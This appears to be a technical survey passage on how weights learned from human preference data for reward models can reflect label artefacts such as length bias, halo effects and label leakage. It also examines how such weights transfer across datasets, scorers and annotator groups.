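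In the restricted fit, criticism, examples and praise all have a weight of zero. Someone comparing these weights with those of another group of readers could not tell whether the first group disliked criticism or was indifferent to it. The negative weights are uncertain, because the cross-validation used only 130 samples, and some of the nine weights estimated from so few votes could have the wrong sign by chance. But reporting −0.20 with a confidence interval, instead of zero, would have shown that uncertainty.

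The weight on overlap, 19.09, is large partly because of the units. Overlap scores stayed near 0.1 even after training, while several other aspects reached 0.4 to 0.8, so a full point of overlap is a very large change. The weight on overlap is about 58 times the weight on suggestions in the unscaled fit, but only about 8 times in a scaled version of the same regression.

Taechoyotin and Acuna trained one model with the human-derived weights, which put nearly all the reward on overlap, and another with equal weights. They found that the first model's reviews tended to be long and repetitive, and judged the equal-weight model's reviews to be better, based on their own reading and not a blind comparison. If their judgment is right, weights learned from people's votes produced reviews that people would like less than those produced with equal weights.

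## Label artefacts that learned weights can pick up

A label artefact is a regularity in the labels that comes from the labelling procedure rather than from what the judges prefer. A sincere liking for long answers is a preference, even if the researcher thinks long answers waste people's time. A length effect is an artefact if it exists only because of the order in which a website displayed the answers, the formula that turned ratings into choices, or the way someone picked the pairs. In general, an effect is an artefact if it would disappear when the same judges compared the same responses under a different labelling procedure.

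Judges' mistakes are harder to classify. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. A model fitted to such ratings would give correctness a low weight. That weight reflects a real preference if the evaluators would have kept their ratings after someone pointed out the errors. Otherwise, it is an artefact of labelling without fact-checking.

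### Labels computed from the sub-axes

UltraFeedback consists of GPT-4's ratings, so anyone who wants preference pairs has to compute them. According to Wang and colleagues, the winner is the response with the higher overall score, or with the higher average of the other four ratings: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. With the average, A wins when

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\left(s_j(A) - s_j(B)\right) > 0$$

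Weights fitted to these labels with the same four ratings can only recover the formula. The smallest weights that put every winner ahead by at least 1 are (1, 1, 1, 1). Pairs that differ by one point on a single rating require each weight to be at least 1, and weights of exactly 1 are enough because the ratings are whole numbers and every winner's total is at least one point higher. A logistic regression with a very light penalty on large weights gives nearly the same ratio. Standardised weights can hide this equal ratio because they also reflect how spread out each rating is.

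A second dataset labelled with the same formula would give the same weights per point, so the weights would look perfectly stable. Transfer to human choices is a better test, but accuracy alone could still miss the problem, since equal weights often predict about as well as fitted ones. The retained gain, however, would be zero, because the transferred weights are the equal-weight baseline. Perfect accuracy on the original dataset is another warning sign, because real judges' choices would hardly ever be that predictable. That sign disappears when a different scorer re-rates the responses. For example, ArmoRM's scores only approximate GPT-4's ratings, and UltraFeedback supplied about a third of the pairs that trained ArmoRM's gate.

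Some computed labels don't involve ratings. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a dataset called RLCD, in which a language model wrote both responses under different prompts. One prompt might include an instruction to generate unhelpful outputs, and the response to the other prompt automatically counted as preferred, without anyone comparing the two. Weights fitted to RLCD therefore reflect how the prompts changed the text.

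### Instructions to annotators

A weight learned from pooled data can depend on the mixture, which the people who assembled the dataset chose. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers picked the more helpful response in one part of the dataset and the more harmful response in the other. Suppose a researcher reverses the picks in the second part, so that the less harmful response wins, and pools the two parts. Detail might have a weight of 0.8 in the helpful part and −0.8 in the harmless part, where a detailed answer to a dangerous request does more damage. If detail scores are equally spread in both parts, a linear fit to the pooled data would give detail a weight of about 0.4 when three-quarters of the pairs come from the helpful part, and about 0 when half do.

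Testing weights learned from the helpful part on the harmless part would expose this as a sign flip. A random split of the pooled data would miss it, because both halves would contain the same mixture. The flip would not mean that the workers had inconsistent values, since they were answering a different question in each part.

Instructions can also differ between datasets that seem to measure the same thing. Go and colleagues describe both HH-RLHF and SHP as pairs of responses "based on helpfulness", but nobody told the Reddit users whose votes SHP uses to choose the most helpful reply, and they may have voted for a funny one instead.

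### Votes, exposure and timing

People can vote only for replies they see. On a discussion site, an early reply collects votes before later ones are posted, and a reply near the top of the page gets more readers. If early replies tend to be short, brevity could get a positive weight even if no voter cares about length.

Earlier replies have more time to collect votes, so SHP keeps only pairs in which the higher-scoring reply was posted later. But because every winner is then a later reply, any quality that later replies have more of will tend to get a positive weight, even if people vote at random. For example, if later replies are longer, people will seem to prefer length. The size of this effect in SHP depends on how much early and late replies differ. Moving the weights to a site that shows both responses at once, such as Chatbot Arena, might reveal the effect. Moving them between SHP's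 subject areas would not, because the same selection rule applies to all of them.

Timing and position do predict votes elsewhere. Spangher and colleagues looked for variables that predict preferences on a mathematics question-and-answer site but don't measure answer quality. An answer's position and whether it was posted first were among the three strongest predictors, both of votes and of which answer the questioner accepted.

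### The halo effect

In the halo effect, a judge's overall impression of something colours the ratings of its separate qualities. It can arise whenever one rater gives both the sub-axis scores and the overall verdict. Suppose a judge cares only about correctness, so that the overall impression $O$ is just how correct the response seems. The judge's written correctness score contains some random error $e$, and the clarity score mixes true clarity $q$ with the overall impression:

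$$s_{\text{correct}} = O + e, \qquad s_{\text{clear}} = q + O$$

Let $O$, $e$ and $q$ be independent, each with variance 1. The best linear prediction of $O$ from the two scores gives each score a weight of 1/3, so clarity seems as important as correctness even though it has no effect on the judge's verdict. Without the halo, correctness would have a weight of 1/2 and clarity a weight of 0.

A transfer test would probably miss halo effects. The case for the test depends on artefacts differing between datasets, but raters are likely to carry the same habit from one dataset to the next. Halo effects also tend to make every weight positive, so the signs will agree across datasets.

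Using a separate scorer, as Go and colleagues did, keeps the judge's overall verdict from influencing the sub-axis scores, but the scorer can still have a halo effect of its own. For example, GPT-3.5 rated a reply that wrongly attributed the Mona Lisa to Gian Lorenzo Bernini about one standard deviation below average for readability, although the reply was easy to read. It rated a similarly plain reply that correctly named Leonardo da Vinci 0.9 standard deviations above average. GPT-3.5 may have marked down the first reply's readability because the attribution was wrong. Across HH-RLHF, Go and colleagues found mostly positive correlations between the sub-axes. They attribute these to overlap in what some sub-axes measure, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern.

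Asking about each quality separately may not be enough. *Style Over Substance* proposes evaluating several dimensions independently instead of merging them into one score. This improved evaluations by language models, particularly of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those by crowdworkers. The workers may have had trouble separating the dimensions or missed the errors.

### Length and formatting

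Singhal and colleagues measured length effects in three datasets. WebGPT's labels came from human annotators, Stack's from upvotes on technical questions, and RLCD's from the prompts described above. They first counted how often the preferred response was longer. Then they trained a reward model on each dataset and calculated the correlation between reward and length across sets of eight responses to the same prompt. Finally, they balanced the data by removing pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each size of length difference, and repeated the training.

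| Dataset | Longer response preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Accuracy after balancing | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

Longer responses won more often in all three datasets, so a transfer test might well find a stable positive weight on length. But no judge chose between the responses in RLCD, so something else must have made its preferred responses longer.

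The reward models also exaggerated the labels' bias towards length. In WebGPT, the longer response won only slightly more than half the time, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues tracked pairs during training and found that the models' predictions had low confidence for most of them. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer response. A decomposed model may inherit this exaggeration if its scores come from a network already trained on preferences, as ArmoRM's do.

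The effect of balancing varied by dataset. On WebGPT, accuracy fell almost to chance, so the original model had apparently learned little besides length and features correlated with it. On Stack, the balanced model kept much of its accuracy. An assistant trained on it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens (word fragments) instead of 257, and simulated judges preferred its answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly fell, even though the data were now balanced.

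These experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and the simulated judges were language models that may have their own length bias. Since then, the largest published measurements have come from voting websites. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Chatbot Arena, added answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages as style features in the Bradley-Terry regression that ranks the models. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone and published the coefficients.

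| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.238 |
| Headings | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Bold passages | 0.014 |
| Emoji | −0.004 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |

The coefficient on length is about eight times the one on headings. In a Bradley-Terry model, a one-unit lead on a feature with a coefficient of 0.238 raises an even chance of winning to 56%. The comparison between features depends on their units, so the table is better evidence that length matters than of how much more it matters than headings.

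The regression also estimates each model's strength, so the length coefficient doesn't just reflect a tendency of better models to write more. In effect, it shows whether a model wins more often when its answer happens to be longer relative to its opponent's. The regression still can't separate a preference for length from a preference for detail.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Loading time is not a quality of the text, so any effect it has on a weight meant to describe the text is an artefact. Long answers usually take longer to appear, so if users penalise the wait, a model that omits loading time will underestimate how much they like long answers. Another site with similar delays would give the same underestimate.

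### How someone selected the pairs

Collecting a dataset's winners and losers in different ways can create artefacts. Spangher and colleagues found and fixed several in their own data. For a *New Yorker* cartoon-caption contest, they took the finalists from the magazine, which uses curly quotation marks, and the other entries from a research website, where the marks were straight or missing. A classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly (AUC 0.996), even in contests left out of its training data. After a first round of cleaning, the AUC fell to 0.730.

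Spangher and colleagues had a similar problem with very short stories. An editor had chosen 50 each year from a longlist, and the researchers at first downloaded the chosen stories from live web pages and the others from an archive. Whether a story came from a live page or the archive predicted the editor's choice with an AUC of 0.90. Once every story came from the archive, the AUC of a classifier based on word frequencies fell from 0.799 to 0.541, barely better than chance.

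A sub-axis for typographic polish would have got a large weight in the original caption data because of a mismatch in quotation marks. Testing the weights on another contest would probably have revealed this artefact, because that contest is unlikely to have the same mismatch.

Selection can also hide a real preference. In Singhal and colleagues' balanced data, length alone can't predict the winner, however much the judges like long answers. A researcher who compared weights learned from the original and balanced data would see the length effect vanish, even though the judges, prompts and instructions were the same.

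### Label leakage

A sub-axis that restates the overall verdict, such as "overall quality", causes label leakage. Unlike the artefacts above, this can happen even when the labels are good, because the problem is in the choice of sub-axes.

Suppose a judge's verdict is $V = s_1 + s_2 + u$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are correctness and clarity and $u$ is everything that nobody scored. A scorer also provides an "overall quality" score $g$, which equals $V$ plus some random error. Let $u$ have variance $\upsilon^2$ and the error variance $\tau^2$, and let both be independent of the other quantities. The best linear prediction of the verdict is then

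$$\hat{V} = (1-k)(s_1 + s_2) + k\,g, \qquad k = \frac{\upsilon^2}{\upsilon^2 + \tau^2}$$

If $\upsilon^2$ is 1 and $\tau^2$ is 0.25, overall quality gets a weight of 0.8, and correctness and clarity get 0.2 each. Without the overall score, correctness and clarity would each get a weight of 1. A more accurate scorer makes the problem worse, because a smaller error gives $g$ a larger share.

The weight on overall quality will transfer well. People choosing between computer programs and people choosing between condolence letters both prefer the response that seems better overall, even if they have nothing else in common. This weight therefore passes the transfer test, but it doesn't explain how people judge responses.

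Leakage is complete if the pairs come from UltraFeedback's overall score and that score is also a sub-axis. ArmoRM's 19 objectives include this score and two other overall ratings, although the gate's pairs come from many sources besides UltraFeedback. Go and colleagues have a milder case, because they used "helpfulness" as a sub-axis to explain choices that they describe as based on helpfulness. On HH-RLHF, with GPT-3.5 as the scorer, "helpfulness" got the largest of the 14 weights, 0.246, narrowly ahead of "enough detail" at 0.235. The prompt for "enough detail" asked whether the reply had enough detail *to be helpful*, so that sub-axis may leak a little too.

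With Flan-T5-XL as the scorer, helpfulness got a weight of only 0.037, but its score still contained useful information. Go and colleagues generated 16 replies to a prompt, picked the one with the highest score, and asked the language model Claude to compare it with a random reply from the same set. Replies picked on helpfulness alone won 70.7% of the time, against 74.2% with all 14 sub-axes, and each figure has a standard error of about 3 points. The other sub-axes probably duplicated much of what the helpfulness score measured, which corresponds to a small $\upsilon^2$ in the formula. The comparison is slightly circular, because the instructions to Claude listed helpfulness first among the qualities to rate.

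Leakage can be hard to recognise from a criterion's name. When Spangher and colleagues predicted upvotes on jokes, "virality/shareability" was one of their two strongest criteria. They count it as part of the mechanics of comedy, but rating a joke's shareability is close to predicting whether people will upvote it.

### Screening criteria for spurious ones

Spangher and colleagues built a procedure to remove such misleading predictors before fitting a model. They call a feature spurious if it predicts the label through something other than the quality of the work, such as how they collected the text or when someone posted it. The procedure has five stages:

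1. Check that the criterion measures something. Its scores must vary, and it must rank known good examples above known bad ones and scrambled text last.
2. Find out which part of the text it responds to. If a criterion called "clear argument" still predicts the label after someone shuffles all the words, it is measuring vocabulary or length.
3. Hold a suspect variable fixed. If the criterion stops predicting the label among texts of similar length or from the same period, it was standing in for that variable.
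4. Process all the texts again in the same way, where possible. Fan-made transcripts of broadcast comedy sketches differed from machine transcripts of unbroadcast ones, and a classifier could separate the two groups with an AUC of 0.73. Using the same speech-recognition system for both lowered this to 0.55.
5. Ask a language model whether the criterion measures the quality of the work or the way someone captured, selected or presented it.

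They tested the procedure by planting an artefact. They added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones, then wrote two criteria that detected it, one with the plausible name "typographic closure after the punchline". Both predicted popularity with an AUC of 0.70, which fell to 0.50 when they compared marked jokes only with each other, and unmarked jokes likewise. The procedure rejected both criteria and none of 112 genuine ones. However, the statistical stages flagged only 6 of the 68 other criteria that ended up classed as spurious, and the rest depended on the language model's classification.

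The screen found between 22 and 70 spurious variables in each of the main tasks. Spangher and colleagues then subtracted the linear effect of these variables from the predictions of the large model trained on the full text.

| What the model predicts | Spurious variables | One of the strongest | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes | 70 | Many short paragraphs | 0.792 | 0.737 |
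| Citations of a paper | 57 | Fashionable vocabulary | 0.884 | 0.773 |
| Acceptance of a paper | 43 | Grammatical slips | 0.777 | 0.654 |
| Joke upvotes | 58 | Overlap with stock jokes | 0.747 | 0.641 |
| Accepted mathematics answers | 36 | Answer position | 0.644 | 0.579 |

The falls probably overstate how much the model relied on spurious variables. Subtracting randomly shuffled variables, which carry no information about the texts, reproduced between 4% and 26% of the fall in ten of thirteen tasks and between 42% and 73% in the other three. The method also removes real quality that correlates with a spurious variable since, as Spangher and colleagues note, a longer story can also be better.

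Answer position is clearly an artefact, but some of the other variables in the table may not be. A reviewer who dislikes grammatical slips or likes fashionable topics has a preference, even if the conference would rather reviewers ignored such things. Spangher and colleagues accept that no statistical test can settle whether such a variable is an artefact. They treat whether length is part of what a community rewards as a decision about what to measure, and their procedure records the decision so that others can challenge it.

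They also specified a transfer test as part of the third stage, but have not yet run it. It would fit the relation between a criterion and the label on one period or source, check it on another, and treat it as a warning if the relation collapses or changes sign. They point out that a real change in taste could give the same result.

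## What happens to weights across datasets and annotator groups

Most of the studies that come closest to testing whether weights transfer either fit new weights for each dataset or judge and compare them, or compare only predictions. Both are weaker than testing the original weights on new data. Refitted weights can show that a quality helps a response in one dataset and hurts it in another, but not how many choices in the second dataset the first dataset's weights would get wrong.

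### The same choices with two scorers

Go and colleagues fitted their 14 weights separately on HH-RLHF and SHP and report no test of one dataset's weights on the other. They published the full list of weights only for HH-RLHF, so readers can't compare the two sets.

Their appendix allows a comparison of the two scorers, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL. Both sets of weights below come from human choices in HH-RLHF, so a change in the judging rule can't explain the differences between them.

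| Sub-axis (higher is better, except for length) | Weight with GPT-3.5 | Weight with Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Length | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Specificity | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| Lack of bias | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Ease of understanding | 0.069 | 0.124 |
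| Attention to context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Lack of repetition | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Grasp of the user's intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| Attention to individual preferences | −0.056 | −0.042 |

Over all 14 weights, the rank correlation between the two scorers is only 0.27 and the cosine similarity is 0.50, although Go and colleagues describe the order of the weights as generally consistent, except for a few features. Detail and factuality come second and third with both scorers, but attention to context moves from tenth to first, and readability from fourth to last. The signs agree on 11 sub-axes, and one of the three disagreements, on the user's intent, involves two weights close to zero.

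Overlap between sub-axes may explain part of the flip on readability. With Flan-T5-XL, readability has a weight of −0.120 and ease of understanding 0.124. If a reply's scores on both rise by one standard deviation, the effects almost cancel out. With GPT-3.5, the same change adds 0.253. The flip is therefore poor evidence that people dislike readable replies, although the estimated benefit of readable writing still differs between the two scorers.

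These differences give a baseline for comparing datasets. If the weights from two datasets with different scorers had a cosine of 0.5, the difference in scorers alone could explain it.

Go and colleagues also ran two checks on predictions. In the first, they trained two models on separate sets of 10,000 examples from the same dataset, used one to pick the best of up to 256 replies, and checked whether the other also scored that reply highly. The two models' scores stayed much closer together than those of two conventional reward models, and 500 training examples were enough to achieve this. The result shows that 14 weights are easy to estimate. Since both sets came from one dataset, any label artefact would have affected both models.

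For the second check, GPT-3.5 reworded the descriptions of the sub-axes. Replies chosen with the reworded descriptions won 71.7% of comparisons judged by Claude, compared with 74.2% for the originals. That difference is well within the margin of error. Go and colleagues don't report how the rewording changed the weights.

The models' success also varied between datasets. With Flan-T5-XL as the scorer, the weighted model beat a conventional reward model by about 15 points on HH-RLHF, 74.2% to 58.8%. On SHP it led by 58.0% to 56.4%, with standard errors of around 4 points on both figures. Because the weights were refitted on each dataset, poor transfer of weights can't explain the smaller gain on SHP.

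### Opposite preferences in different datasets

A much wider comparison covers seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, SHP, PRISM and conversations from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, let a computer discover the sub-axes in each dataset instead of writing a list beforehand. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, so their results say little about correctness. For each dataset, they did the following:

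1. Convert both responses in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using a few features from a larger set. They used 32 features, of which about four are active in an average pair.
3. Ask a language model to describe each feature in words, based on five pairs in which it is strong. Have another model label 300 other pairs using only the description, and drop the feature if the labels don't match it significantly.
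4. Estimate the effect of each remaining feature on the choices.

The last step uses a logistic regression with one feature at a time:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the difference between the responses on feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Movva and colleagues convert each coefficient $\beta_j$ into the average change in a response's chance of winning when it has the feature, with length held constant. Some of their results are below.

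| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| SHP (Reddit) | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| SHP (Reddit) | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
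| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |

The datasets clearly conflict on refusals and informality. HH-RLHF annotators favour refusing violent or illegal requests, while refusing is the strongest negative feature in LMArena. Reddit users like informality and jokes, but HH-RLHF and PRISM annotators dislike them. Movva and colleagues warn that developers who mix such datasets may be training on contradictory signals.

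Each dataset has its own features, so these are not strictly sign flips. The HH-RLHF feature concerns violent or illegal requests, and the LMArena feature concerns refusals in general. People could consistently want an assistant to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones, in which case a dataset's overall preference would depend on its mix of prompts. But LMArena users don't seem to fit this pattern, since Movva and colleagues found that they often voted for toxic content over refusals.

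Because the regression tests one feature at a time, it also doesn't control for any other quality except length. If formal responses in PRISM are usually better informed, the weight on formality will include the effect of being better informed.

The last two rows of the table show another difficulty with signs. PRISM's annotators disliked both definitive opinions and refusals to give an opinion, which makes sense if they wanted a neutral but informative answer. Such annotators would prefer the middle of a single sub-axis running from silence through neutrality to strong opinion. The fitted weight would be positive in a dataset that mostly pairs silence with neutrality and negative in one that mostly pairs neutrality with strong opinion.

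Which preferences a dataset can reveal also depends on how its responses were generated. PRISM and a later dataset, Community Alignment, gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM took responses from 21 language models, and its pairs differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model to write four responses expressing diverse values, so its responses differ in content, such as whether they discuss the environment. If none of the pairs differ on a sub-axis, the data can't determine its weight, and reporting a weight of zero would wrongly suggest that the judges were indifferent.

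The features capture a substantial part of people's choices, but not all of it. On average, they predicted choices with an AUC of 0.672, against 0.766 for a conventional reward model. Some Community Alignment annotators also gave reasons for their choices, and 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. This is modest evidence that the features describe how people judge, since people's accounts of their own reasons are often wrong.

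### Shared reasons and shared weights

Other work emphasises what people have in common. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) report in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* that 21 categories cover more than 89% of the preferences they found in Chatbot Arena, and that this small set generalises. They asked GPT-4o to explain why a person might have preferred the winner in each of 18,319 pairs, then had it group the resulting 4,469 different phrases into 230 categories. The 21 are those that appeared in at least 1% of the pairs. The most common were clarity (48%), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%).

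The 89% is a share of the distinct phrases, not the share of variation in people's choices that the 21 categories explain. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted no weights in this analysis. They use "generalises" to mean that the categories work for different topics within Chatbot Arena, not on another dataset.

They also checked the categories with 50 human raters. Each rater saw 20 pairs of responses and which one someone else had preferred, then chose possible reasons from a list. Raters selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" only about 8% of the time. This shows that people find the explanations plausible, but the person who made the original choice may have had a different reason.

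People can share a list of reasons and still weight them differently. GPT-4o gave conciseness as a reason in 15% of the pairs and thoroughness in 39%, and these two often conflict. If one group prefers thoroughness and another prefers conciseness, the same 21 categories could describe both groups well even though their weights on these two reasons had opposite signs.

*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, apparently a forerunner of the work by Movva and colleagues, reports that five to ten concepts account for much of the predictable preference in each of six datasets. The later results show that the concepts themselves can differ considerably from one dataset to the next.

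### People and language models as judges

A comparison of judges is easier to interpret when they judge the same responses. For the Preference Dissection data, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, had 32 language models judge the same pairs of responses as Chatbot Arena's visitors. They asked each model which response better addressed the user's query, presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results because models often favour whichever response comes first.

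GPT-4-Turbo rated the responses on most of 29 properties, such as clarity, friendliness and support for the user's opinions. Li and colleagues measured length directly and had GPT-4-Turbo count errors at three levels of severity. For each property, they recorded only whether response A was better than, equal to or worse than response B (+1, 0 or −1), which avoids comparing different units. They fitted a separate set of weights for each judge, treating all the human visitors as one judge. They assumed in advance that every weight was probably close to zero, which shrinks weights with little data behind them toward zero. The fitted models predicted about 80% of most judges' choices.

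The results below concern errors. Each percentage is the estimated chance that a response wins if it is better on that property alone, averaged over prompt types.

| Judge | No severe errors | No moderate errors | No minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.9% | 52.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.2% | 58.0% | 50.1% |
| Highest among the other 31 models | 65.3% | 55.7% | 50.5% |

Noisier choices by people could explain some of these smaller effects, but not a different order of the properties. In casual conversation and questions of opinion, people's top property was length, while GPT-4-Turbo's was the absence of severe errors. When users expressed an opinion in the prompt, they most favoured responses that supported it, but this property was not in GPT-4-Turbo's top three. Some of these rankings come from only a few hundred pairs and could be partly due to chance, but noise alone is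 unlikely to explain them all.

A more serious concern is that GPT-4-Turbo both identified the errors and was one of the judges. If it wrongly identifies a severe error in a response, it will probably also vote against that response. This raises its weight on errors and makes people who know better seem not to care about them. Four of the researchers checked the error annotations and agreed with 85% of them, so false errors can't be very common. Real errors that visitors failed to notice would have the same effect, and these could be common.

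Li and colleagues also tested whether deliberately changing the properties changes judges' scores. When they prompted or trained models to write in ways that a language-model judge favoured, scores rose. Adding the least favoured properties lowered them. The differences reached 0.59 points on MT-Bench, a benchmark scored from 1 to 10, and 31.9 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, scored from 0 to 100. This supports a causal reading of some of the language models' weights, but it doesn't test the human weights, because language models judge both benchmarks.

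*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared people with newer models, using features that a sparse autoencoder found. When a response fulfilled a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing it, the effect on its win rate was about four percentage points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for people. The other models were closer to people. LMArena's users strongly dislike refusals, so one would expect a difference in this direction.

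A model's preference weights can also depend on whether it is judging text or writing it. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) estimated how much factors such as fluency and length matter to people and to language models. The models' weights were closer to people's when the models evaluated text than when they wrote it. Weights learned from a model's judgments may therefore predict poorly what it writes.

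Kitch and Shah compared how people, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B combine scores on several criteria into an overall score when reviewing scientific papers. They fitted a flexible function to each kind of reviewer rather than linear weights, which they warn can be misleading. GPT-4o's function was significantly closer to the human one than Llama's, and GPT-4o was also more consistent from one review to another. However, each reviewer supplied both the criterion scores and the overall score, so a stronger halo effect in one group would change its function even if all the groups valued the same things.

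Differences between individual reviewers can affect conference decisions. In reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Kitch and Shah found that the score for a paper's contribution predicted its overall rating far better than the scores for soundness or presentation did. They then used a single function for all reviewers to calculate an overall rating from each reviewer's criterion scores. Under a simplified model of the conference's decisions, replacing the actual ratings with the calculated ones would change almost 16% of decisions. Some of these changes may be due to considerations that none of the three criteria captures.

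### Differences between individual annotators

Pooling all the human visitors, as Li and colleagues did, can hide disagreement between them. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared the same 60 pairs of short stories written by language models. They chose the better story overall and on five dimensions: authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotion provocation and narrative complexity. They all had the same instructions and definitions.

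The annotators barely agreed, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.07 (1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance). One story in each pair came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering. One annotator preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of the pairs, and another in 37%. The researchers examined completion times and the effect of leaving out each annotator, among other checks, and concluded that the disagreement was probably genuine. They suggest that annotators weighted the five dimensions differently.

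This is a good design for comparing people, but 60 choices are too few to estimate one person's weights precisely. If each dimension is coded as +1 when the annotator preferred the first story on it and −1 otherwise, each weight would have a standard error of at least $1/\sqrt{60 \times 0.25}$, or about 0.26, even if the dimensions were uncorrelated. A dimension with no effect could by chance get a weight of 0.5. In an otherwise even choice, switching that dimension from −1 to +1 would then appear to raise the probability of choosing the first story from 38% to 62%. Correlation between the dimensions makes the estimates even less precise. The annotators also scored the dimensions themselves, so a difference between two people's weights may reflect different halo effects.

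The same work also shows a model judge transferring poorly to new stories, although it wasn't designed to test this. The researchers built the judge from several language models and chose the settings that best matched human ratings of an earlier set of stories, with a correlation of 0.64. They then scored the new stories with the plain average of the five dimensions. The judge preferred the reasoning model in 98.3% of the pairs, while people preferred it in 55.2% of their votes, so the judge can have agreed with at most about 57% of individual votes. The weights were equal throughout, so something else must have caused the failure, such as a bias in the scores or smaller differences in quality between the new stories.

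Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, accept that people differ and build this into the reward model:

$$r_h(A) = \sum_j w_{h,j}\, \phi_j(A)$$

The features $\phi_j$ are the same for everyone, while person $h$ has their own weights $w_{h,j}$. The model learns the features from many raters' choices. For a new person, it keeps those features and fits only new weights, by ordinary logistic regression. Unlike ArmoRM's sub-axes, the features have no names and nobody rated them separately.

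In their main experiments, Barreto and colleagues simulated users by defining 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length and number of adverbs, and giving each user a weight of +1 or −1 on every property. This allows $2^{13}$, or 8,192, possible users. The model was given only their choices and had to learn suitable features itself. After ten choices from a new user, it correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten choices in a prompt, did no better than chance.

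As a control, Barreto and colleagues trained a conventional reward model on the pooled choices, without telling it who had made them, and then fitted personal weights to its internal features. This did no better than making no adjustment. Pooled training had apparently discarded the information that distinguishes one user from another. This is especially relevant to choosing a scorer, because one trained on pooled preferences, as ArmoRM's was, may likewise make groups look more alike than they are.

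In a more realistic experiment, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as raters, because each had learned from real people's choices. They held out one reward model at a time, trained on the others, and fitted weights for the held-out one from 50 examples. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. They used only pairs on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so the result shows that personal weights help when raters disagree, but not how often raters disagree.

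Movva and colleagues fitted personal weights for real annotators in the Community Alignment dataset, and a few examples per person were enough to improve predictions of that person's other choices. However, the annotators may have been judging different kinds of conversation. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), they usually chose their own topics, and only about 2% of conversations began with a ready-made prompt. If one annotator asked about holidays and another about politics, their weights could differ because of the topics, even if their preferences were the same.

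### Countries and demographic groups

Comparing groups requires many people in each group as well as many choices. Barreto and colleagues prove a result that shows why. Suppose $m$ raters each judge $n$ pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference between a fixed model's average error on these data and its true average error is at most

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18gm\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

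$V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance of a single rater's errors, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average error from one rater to another. Collecting more choices per rater reduces only the $V_{\text{within}}$ term. With invented variances of 0.2 and 0.05 and $\delta$ at 5%, 420 judgements from seven people give a limit of 0.47, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1, while 420 judgements from 420 people give a limit of 0.07. The formula is about prediction error, but weights have the same problem, because those learned from a few annotators in one country may mostly reflect the annotators' personal tastes.

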